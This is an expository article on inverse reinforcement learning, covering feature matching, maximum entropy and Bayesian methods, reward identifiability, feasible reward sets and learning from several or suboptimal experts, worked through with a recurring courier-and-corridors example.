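# Inverse reinforcement learning with partial observation, incomplete models, several reward functions and nonlinear rewards

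## How inverse reinforcement learning works and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. For many tasks, nobody can write that function with confidence. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, lane position and distance from pedestrians. Someone who drives well may still be unable to put a weight on each of these, so it is easier to record good driving than to specify its reward function.

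The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the same idea, under the name inverse optimal control, to work by Kalman in 1964. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists applications including a model helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, and the prediction of taxi routes and pedestrian movements. Russell also had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward function is itself of interest.

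The literature calls the observed agent the expert, whether or not it acts well, and the observer the learner.

### The decision process and the inverse problem

Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics T(s′|s,a), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives t steps from now enters the total with weight γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

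A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. Its value in state s is the expected discounted total of reward from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, π ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions.

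The inverse problem is to find an R that explains the expert's behaviour, given that behaviour and the rest of the MDP. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the expert behaves optimally, so they looked for an R that makes the observed behaviour optimal. They treated three cases of increasing realism. In the first, the learner knows the expert's entire policy and the state space is small enough for a table of rewards. In the second, the state space may be infinite and a linear function approximates the reward. In the third, the learner has only a finite set of trajectories. In all three cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among them, preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

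Assuming that an agent acts optimally can lead to strange conclusions about its rewards. For example, a courier can reach a door through a long, dry corridor or a short, wet one. Over 100 trips, the courier takes the dry corridor 80 times and the wet one 20 times. An optimal agent mixes two actions only when it is indifferent between them, so if the courier acts optimally on every trip, the two corridors must have exactly equal value. This is strange because taking the dry corridor four times as often suggests that the courier prefers it.

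The usual remedy is to assume that the expert chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Under a Boltzmann policy the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1 the courier's odds satisfy

P(dry) / P(wet) = exp(Q_dry − Q_wet) = 80/20 = 4

and the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39 in favour of the dry corridor. At a temperature of one half, which describes a more exact chooser, the same 100 trips imply a difference of only 0.69. The behaviour fixes the ratio of value difference to temperature, and the temperature itself is an assumption.

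### Linear rewards and feature matching

A table with a separate reward for every state is hard to estimate and of little use in a new place. Early methods therefore built the reward from features, measurable properties of a state or action, with one weight for each:

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

The learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. The courier example needs only two features, one for the long corridor and one for the wet corridor. Each equals 1 when the courier is in that corridor and 0 otherwise. A courier who dislikes both corridors has two negative weights.

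Linearity has a consequence that much of the field rests on. The value of a policy is an expected sum of rewards, each reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weights do not change from step to step, so they come out in front of the expectation:

value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t,a_t) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(s_t,a_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. These k numbers contain everything about the policy that affects its value. For the courier, they are 0.8 for length and 0.2 for wetness, since each trip involves a single choice and discounting has no effect.

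Suppose now that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng bound the difference in value between the two policies with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner need not know which w is the true one. A policy that takes the dry corridor 80 per cent of the time earns what the courier earns, however much the courier minds walking or wet shoes. A policy that always takes the dry corridor has feature expectations of 1 and 0, and it may earn more or less than the courier depending on the weights.

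Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm. It starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below ε, at which point some random mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the expert. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features and in proportion to the inverse square of ε(1 − γ), so longer horizons require more demonstrations.

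The method guarantees performance. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, and it does not need to for imitation in an unchanged environment. The reward matters when the environment changes. If the building gets a third corridor, a record of how often the courier used the first two gives the learner no policy for the new one, but weights on length and wetness still apply.

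### Maximum entropy IRL

More than one distribution over paths can match the demonstrated features. If there were two long dry corridors with identical features, every way of splitting the courier's 80 dry trips between them would match the demonstrations equally well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses between them using a principle from statistics, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would express a preference that the data don't support.

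The derivation works with whole trajectories. Write ζ for a trajectory, f_ζ for the sum of the features along it, and f̃ for the average of those sums over the demonstrations. The learner looks for probabilities P(ζ) that maximize −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to the constraint

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

and to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector θ, the derivative with respect to P(ζ) vanishes when ln P(ζ) equals θ·f_ζ plus a constant. When the dynamics are deterministic, then, the distribution is

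P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e.

To find θ the learner maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, whose gradient has a simple form:

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's own. If the expert shows more of a feature than the current model predicts, that feature's weight goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the two expectations match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. With deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where the search could get stuck.

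In the courier's case, the search might start with both weights at zero. The model then predicts a 50–50 split, and the gradient is (0.8 − 0.5, 0.2 − 0.5), or (0.3, −0.3). A full step along the gradient raises the predicted share of dry trips to about 65 per cent, and further steps bring it to 80 per cent, at weights of about 0.69 for length and −0.69 for wetness. The positive weight on length would mean that the courier enjoys a long walk. Weights of −1 and −2.39 are more plausible, since the courier then dislikes both length and wetness. They give the same probabilities because the demonstrations determine only the difference between the weights, about 1.39.

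If the second long dry corridor is added to the model, the maximum entropy solution assigns 40 per cent of trips to each of the two dry corridors, and the inferred difference drops from 1.39 to ln 2, about 0.69. The estimate therefore depends on how many alternatives the model contains, even when the courier's trips stay the same.

No computer can list all the trajectories in a large problem. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the listing with a backward pass that computes, for each state, the summed exponential reward of all paths onward from it. In logarithms this becomes a pair of equations close to those of ordinary dynamic programming, now known as the soft Bellman equations. Their general form, with a discount factor and random transitions, is

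Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions a

and the policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Replacing the second line with V(s) = max Q(s,a) would give the standard Bellman equation for an optimal agent. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, always a little above the largest entry, and the excess grows with the number of good alternatives. If the dry corridor is worth 0 and the wet one −1.39, the soft value of the junction is ln 1.25, or 0.22. A forward pass then carries the policy through the dynamics to obtain the learner's expected visits to each state, and from those its feature expectations.

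The 2008 method handled random dynamics with an approximation that, in logarithms, replaces the expectation in the first equation above with ln Σ T(s′|s,a) exp V(s′). For an action that leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and −2, the expectation is −1, but the approximation gives about −0.57, as though the agent had some influence over which state came next. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis developed the principle of maximum causal entropy, in which each choice may depend only on what has already happened, and this yields the equations above. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

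Ziebart and colleagues tested the original method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. Twenty-two features described properties such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route, which requires no learning, still scored 72.4 per cent, and a rival IRL method that maximizes margins scored 75.3 per cent. The improvement is statistically significant.

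### Bayesian IRL

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem holds too little information for a single answer, and computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead. The learner starts with a prior P(R) and treats each observed action as evidence. The likelihood of an action is of Boltzmann form:

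P(a|s,R) = exp(α Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(α Q*(s,b)), summed over the actions b

The parameter α is one over the temperature and represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, so the likelihood of the demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its actions. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of R is proportional to that product times the prior.

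With α = 1 and a flat prior on the difference between the corridors, the courier's 100 trips give a posterior centred near 1.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Values between roughly 0.9 and 1.9 are credible. A difference of zero, which would mean the courier is indifferent, is not credible, because the trips are about 200 million times more probable at a difference of 1.39.

The prior encodes outside knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states probably have negligible reward, and a distribution with peaks at both extremes when only a few goal states matter. They also prove that the learner can get a policy by averaging the reward function over the posterior and solving the MDP for that average. This again relies on linearity. The value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so its expected value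 over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function.

Computing the posterior is the hard part, because each candidate R requires solving the MDP again to obtain Q*. The PolicyWalk algorithm moves at random through neighbouring reward functions and adjusts the previous optimal policy at each step, which usually takes little computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples values and derives the rewards from them, which takes far less computation. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and extended this kind of sampling to continuous ones.

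For a single choice like the courier's, the Bayesian likelihood and the maximum entropy model coincide. They differ when one choice leads to another. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first step. A Boltzmann policy based on Q* gives each of the two possible first steps a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a step get a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives every route a third, because having two options after the shared first step raises its soft value. On the taxi data, an action-based model of the first kind predicted routes almost as well as the maximum entropy model, with 77.3 per cent of the distance shared, but it assigned clearly lower probability to the routes that drivers took. The inferred reward depends on whether human choices follow either rule, which is a separate empirical question.

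### Measuring success

Nobody knows the taxi drivers' true reward function, so Ziebart and colleagues could test only predictions. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward and can compare it with the learned one. The numerical difference between the two is a poor measure of how well the learner will act. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the difference enormous but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, if the true rewards are 0 for the dry corridor and −0.1 for the wet one, a learned reward that swaps them is off by only 0.1 at each corridor, yet the learner takes the wrong one every time. Counting the states in which the learned and true policies disagree can also mislead, as Arora and Doshi point out, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

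They recommend the inverse learning error, ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂_E}‖. Here π_E is the expert's policy, π̂_E is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and V is a policy's value under the true reward. The double bars denote the size of the difference over all states. The error is zero when the policies are the same, and also when they differ but are both optimal. Computing it requires the true reward, so *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), an earlier version of their survey, limits it to formative evaluation, in which developers test a method while they still control the task.

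Inverse learning error works best as a measure when the expert is optimal. Suppose the courier's dry corridor is worth 0 and the wet one −1.39, and the learner recovers these values exactly. The optimal policy always takes the dry corridor and earns 0, while the courier, who takes the wet one on 20 of 100 trips, averages −0.28. The inverse learning error is therefore 0.28, even though the learned reward is exact and the learner does better than the expert. If the learner instead uses the Boltzmann policy for the same reward, the error is zero. Reported errors are therefore comparable only between studies that derive the policy in the same way.

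### What the basic methods take for granted

All of these calculations used information that a real observer may not have. In Arora and Doshi's description, the classical learner sees every state and action and knows the transition probabilities. They group the extensions of IRL by what is missing or different: imperfect perception, an incomplete model, several reward functions, and nonlinear reward functions.

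The learner's perception is imperfect if its camera misses part of the building or if it sometimes mistakes one corridor for the other. The 80 and the 20 are then themselves estimates. The expert's perception can also be imperfect. A courier who cannot tell from the junction whether the floor is wet today chooses based on a belief about it, and the basic MDP does not represent beliefs.

A model can be incomplete because it lacks transition probabilities, such as how often the short corridor is blocked, or because it lacks reward features. If the courier avoids the short corridor because of a barking dog, and the model has no feature for the dog, the weight on wetness will include the courier's dislike of the dog. Abbeel and Ng showed that imitation still works when the features omit a small part of the reward, because the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest reward that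 the features fail to capture. Their bound applies only to the policy's value, so the weight on wetness can still be wrong.

The assumption of a single reward function fails if the 100 trips come from two couriers, one who always stays dry and one who is always in a hurry. The average of 1.39 describes neither courier. Linearity fails for a courier who minds wet shoes only when carrying paper, because separate weights on wetness and cargo cannot reproduce a dislike of the combination. The designer can add the combination as a separate feature, but only if someone has thought of it beforehand. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network for the reward to overcome the limits of a linear one.

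## Many reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Even if every assumption of the basic methods holds, and the learner has watched the expert for long enough to know the policy exactly, the policy does not determine the reward function. This problem is called identifiability, the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward function only partially identifiable, because several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data.

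### Potential shaping and the free choice of values

Ng, Harada and Russell described one form of the ambiguity in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the first step adds −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the second adds −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The second term of each step cancels the first term of the next, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The cancellation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so potential shaping preserves the ranking in every environment with the same discount factor. For the courier, a potential of −2 at the junction and 0 at the door adds 2 to the reward of both corridors.

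Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards that fit a given policy in a given environment. They assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman equations, that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature, and that the reward depends on the state and the action. At temperature 1 the policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

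ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

In this equation V is the value function of the true reward. Cao and colleagues prove that any other function of the state can take its place. Choose a number v(s) for each state at will, and define r from the last equation with v instead of V. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation then becomes

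ln Σ exp( r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] ) = ln Σ π(a|s) exp v(s) = v(s)

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r, and with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. The arbitrary v is the value function of the new reward, and the policy for that reward is the observed π.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state.

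If everything after delivery is worth 0, the courier's problem has one free number, the value V of standing at the junction. The reward is ln 0.8 + V, or −0.22 + V, for the dry corridor and ln 0.2 + V, or −1.61 + V, for the wet corridor. Every choice of V gives 80 dry trips in 100.

Now suppose that the courier can also turn back at the junction, and that the learner knows turning back to be worth 0. The courier then turns back with probability 1/(1 + exp V), so rewards that were indistinguishable with two corridors make different predictions:

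| V at the junction | Dry corridor | Wet corridor | Dry trips, two corridors | Turns back, if possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 0 | −1.39 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.92 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% | 29% |
| 2.22 | 2 | 0.61 | 80% | 10% |

A courier with rewards of 2 and 0.61 enjoys the walk and rarely gives it up, while one with rewards of 0 and −1.39 has little reason to continue.

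### When the ambiguity matters

A learner that only has to imitate the courier in the original building can use any row of the table. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in general. If the expert follows a Boltzmann policy or a maximum causal entropy policy, all reward functions that fit the policy rank every possible policy in the same order, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. An optimal policy contains less information, because two reward functions can share their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Both results assume that the model of the expert's behaviour is correct. A wrong model of the behaviour or the dynamics adds further errors.

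Transfer to a new environment has no such guarantee. The disagreement about turning back arises because the demonstrations do not determine the level of the corridors, while the learner's knowledge fixes the level of turning back. Potential shaping alone would not have caused this disagreement, because it would have added 2 to turning back as well.

A change in the dynamics has a similar effect when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose the wet corridor floods on half of all trips, and the courier's average reward there is −1.39. The reward might be −2.78 in a flood and 0 otherwise, or 10 in a flood and −12.78 otherwise. Both pairs average −1.39, so they produce the same behaviour. If a new drain cuts flooding to one trip in ten, the first pair averages −0.28 and the second −10.5. Skalse and Abate call the change from one pair to the other an S′-redistribution, and they show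 that two reward functions have the same Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

They measure the damage with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. If the dynamics differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment can be at distance 1 in the new one, ranking policies in opposite orders. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, as long as actions have some influence on the next state. A tiny change can have this effect because the theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. In the example, replacing the 10 with 10 million and lowering the other number to keep the same average would make even a small change in flooding matter. The result describes the worst pair of rewards, so a learner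 with a reason to exclude enormous rewards faces less risk.

### Choosing one reward function

Most IRL methods return only one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, so they need a rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell chose the one that gave the observed policy the widest margin over other policies. Maximum entropy IRL determines the distribution over paths but not always the weights. The courier's weights ended at 0.69 and −0.69, the third row of the table, only because the search started at zero and each step changed the two weights by equal and opposite amounts.

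A Bayesian learner with independent Gaussian priors, both centred on zero and equally wide, would centre its estimate on the same common level. More trips would narrow its distribution for the difference between the corridors, but its posterior for the common level would stay equal to the prior. Another rule takes the centroid, the average of all the rewards that fit. If each corridor's reward can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, the centroid is again 0.69 and −0.69. The three rules agree because they are all symmetric around zero, not because of the courier's trips. If we assume that nobody enjoys carrying parcels down a corridor and restrict the range to −3 to 0, the centroid moves to −0.81 and −2.19, and the predicted share of trips on which the courier turns back rises from 29 to 64 per cent.

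Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review the margin, entropy and Bayesian rules and several others, and observe that none is guaranteed to recover the true reward function.

### The feasible reward set and its worst member

Another approach keeps the whole set. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour, and Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues developed its theory in papers from 2021 and 2023. The definition depends on the assumed behaviour. For an optimal expert with policy π_E, the set is

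{ r : J(π_E; r) = max over π of J(π; r) }

where J(π; r) is the expected total reward of π under r. For an expert who may fall short of the optimum by up to t, the condition becomes J(π_E; r) ≥ max J(π; r) − t. Each further piece of evidence defines another set, and the learner keeps the intersection.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for acting on such a set. The learner has to choose some object x, which may be a policy, a prediction or a reward function, and a loss L(r,x) measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward. Their robust choice minimizes the largest loss:

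x = argmin over x of max over feasible r of L(r,x)

The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. Minimising the worst-case loss differs from the common practice of picking an arbitrary feasible reward and treating it as true. When the task is to output a reward function, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the feasible set. This centre may lie outside the set.

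In the courier example, the usefulness of the demonstrations depends on the task. Every feasible reward makes the dry corridor better than the wet one by 1.39, so the uninformativeness is zero for that comparison. But the share of trips on which the courier will turn back can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on which feasible reward is correct. The robust prediction is 50 per cent and can be wrong by 50 points, so the demonstrations are useless for this question. If the learner also knows that the courier enjoys neither corridor, the share is at least 44 per cent. The robust prediction then rises to 72 per cent, and the largest possible error falls to 28 points.

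Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one kind of task, estimating how much an agent prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest difference that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint. In their example, an agent walks along a road past three kinds of item, and the unknown reward gives each kind a value. After six pieces of evidence, drawn from demonstrations, comparisons of policies and comparisons of trajectories, the possible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary feasible reward for the estimate could have given an error as large as 1.64.

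With finite data the learner must also estimate the policies and the dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli prove that Rob-ReL comes within ε of the best worst-case loss, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of trajectories recorded from each policy is of order

S A H⁵ / (ε² ξ²) · log(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and H steps. Estimating the dynamics behind each demonstration takes more, with log(1/δ) replaced by S + log(1/δ). The number ξ is the slack in the constraints, and the proof assumes that some reward satisfies all of them with at least that much to spare. No reward can do this for an expert who must be exactly optimal, since nobody exceeds the optimum, so the guarantee applies only when each demonstration comes with a positive allowance for error. The bound concerns the comparison of two policies and is not a count of the samples needed to estimate the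 whole feasible set.

### Experts in several environments

More informative demonstrations can remove the ambiguity that the methods above leave in place. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an expert in several suitably chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Their expert acts optimally, so the scale of the reward does not affect its behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant when the expert follows the soft Bellman equations at a known temperature.

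Suppose that in a second building the wet corridor curves back to the junction, so a courier who takes it has to choose again. The corridors have the same rewards as before, and the discount factor is 0.9. A courier with rewards of 0 for the dry corridor and −1.39 for the wet one now picks the dry corridor on 76 per cent of choices. A courier with rewards of 2 and 0.61 picks it on 1.4 per cent, because this courier gains reward from every trip round the loop.

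The learner can work backwards from these shares. If it observes 76 per cent (more exactly, 75.7), the log odds are 1.14. This must equal the difference between the corridors' rewards minus 0.9V₂, the discounted value of being back at the junction, so 1.14 = 1.39 − 0.9V₂ and V₂ is 0.28. The dry corridor's reward is then ln 0.757 + 0.28, which is 0, and the wet corridor's is −1.39, so the second building fixes the level of the rewards, which the first left open.

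In general, each environment i has its own unknown value function vⁱ, and the reward equation must give the same r in both environments. Write T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action a. For each state and action there is one linear equation in the 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix with the rows

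[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ], for every action a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be higher, because adding a constant to all rewards never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in a form that is hard to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it in terms of potential shaping: identification fails when a non-trivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way in both.

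The courier's problem has two states, the junction and the door. With the original building and the looped one, the matrix has rank 3, as the theorem requires. Two couriers in the original building who differ only in their discount factors give a matrix of rank 2. Both corridors lead to the same door, so patience makes no difference to the choice and the second courier adds no information. Changing the discount factor is enough when actions lead to sufficiently different places. Rolland and colleagues note that this condition is the same one under which a single expert identifies a reward that does not depend on the action, if one exists. The claim that adversarial IRL, a method based on neural networks, recovers transferable rewards depends on a restriction of this kind.

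A deadline can also provide the information that a second environment would. Cao and colleagues consider an expert with a finite horizon, a reward that does not change over time and a known final reward. As the deadline approaches, the expert gives less weight to the distant future, and the resulting changes in its policy make it possible to separate immediate rewards from later ones. With deterministic dynamics, a horizon of d + 1 steps is sufficient if every state lies within d steps of the starting state and the expert can stay in the starting state.

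Rolland and colleagues checked their condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 (2 × 18 − 1) in every case. They also tested a grid of 100 cells where moves went astray with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other, and recovered the reward up to a constant. They could also do this in the grid when the two experts differed only in their discount factor.

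Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward in an environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose evolution depends only on its own past. A courier's choices cannot show whether they like sunny days, because nothing they do changes the weather. For the same reason, this ambiguity may be harmless. They also give another rank condition, under which every reward that fits the first two experts yields an optimal policy in a given third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous. In a 400-state grid with random wind, four experts under different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal agent for other winds, and adding more experts did not improve the result.

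In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, a firm decides how much capital to buy while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, and the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The reward could still predict the firm's behaviour when productivity became far more volatile. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, the corresponding rank condition held and they recovered the weights exactly, with no free constant. This assumes that the three quantities are the right features.

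Small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so a learner that estimates the transition probabilities may find full rank when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which the estimated matrix passes only if it is far enough from losing rank, relative to the estimation error. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Cao and colleagues note that the reward may be identifiable in theory from two environments that barely differ, but small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the recovered reward.

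### Choosing the environments

If the learner can decide where to observe the expert, it can look for environments that resolve the remaining ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter an object's mass or friction, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one of a finite list of possible dynamics and receives m trajectories from an expert who is soft-optimal at a known temperature. The reward is linear in known features, and its weights have a known bound.

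The method uses the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the weights. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights noticeably changes the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to determine the weights closely. Changing the weights in a direction with zero curvature, such as one due to potential shaping, does not change the behaviour. The learner adds up the curvature from all demonstrations so far and compares it with what each available environment would contribute. It then requests a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain. Since the curvature depends on the unknown weights, the algorithm begins with a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn.

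After the warm-up, Villin and colleagues bound how much of the expert's reward a policy trained on the learned reward would lose in the worst environment on the list. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most of order d⋆d_U/(nm), where d_U is the number of reward directions that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related measure of dimension that includes noise. The proof requires that the warm-up take at most half the rounds and that m not exceed a limit that grows with the square of the horizon. The number of environments on the list does not appear in this bound. If the environments are instead used in turn throughout, that number can replace d_U, which makes the bound worse when the list is long and repetitive. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term for directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce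 that term.

In simulations with 20 states, five actions and ten possible dynamics, the choice of dynamics made no difference when all ten revealed the same information, but it did with an uneven mixture. For that mixture, Villin and colleagues tested the rewards learned from 100 trajectories on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The worst-case loss was 0.126 for active selection without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.165 for an earlier method that also designs environments, 0.196 for taking the dynamics in turn, and 0.244 for IRL in a single environment. In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. Active selection performed best without the warm-up, although the guarantee requires one, and Villin and colleagues regard their warm-up as too cautious.

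The algorithm often selected mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. Demonstrations of the expert reaching a goal would have shown this less clearly. All the test environments were small enough for exact calculation. The approach needs a separate optimal policy for each environment, so how much computation it would need on larger problems is an open question.

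### Suboptimal demonstrators

Experts who make mistakes can also narrow the feasible set, if the learner knows roughly how bad the mistakes are. Earlier work by Poiani and colleagues showed this for suboptimal experts observed alongside an optimal one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dispense with the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε_k on the reward lost through imperfect behaviour, and a reward function r is feasible if

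max over π of J(π; r) − J(π_k; r) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

The method makes no Boltzmann assumption. It restricts rewards to non-negative numbers that add up to 1, because the limits would otherwise have no fixed scale. The constraints become linear once the learner adds each state's value as an unknown, so standard linear programming can handle them.

Leaving the normalization aside, a learner that knows the courier loses at most 0.1 per trip on average can limit how much better one corridor is than the other. If the dry corridor is better by D, the 20 wet trips in 100 produce an average loss of 0.2D per trip, so D is at most 0.5. If the wet corridor is better, the 80 dry trips are the mistakes, and it can be better by at most 0.125. The Boltzmann estimate of 1.39 falls outside this range because it implies an average loss of 0.28 per trip. A declared limit and a temperature are competing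 assumptions about the same mistakes. A difference of zero remains possible however many couriers the learner observes, because no choice is a mistake when all options are equal.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to the declared limit, on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. They also bound how far the optimal policy can fall short under any reward still in the set, assuming that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. The shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are small. It can also be small when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, if their constraints together rule out each seriously wrong reward. To choose a reward from the set, Kim and colleagues maximize the gap between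 the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be worse, which excludes a constant reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose a centroid for a similar purpose.

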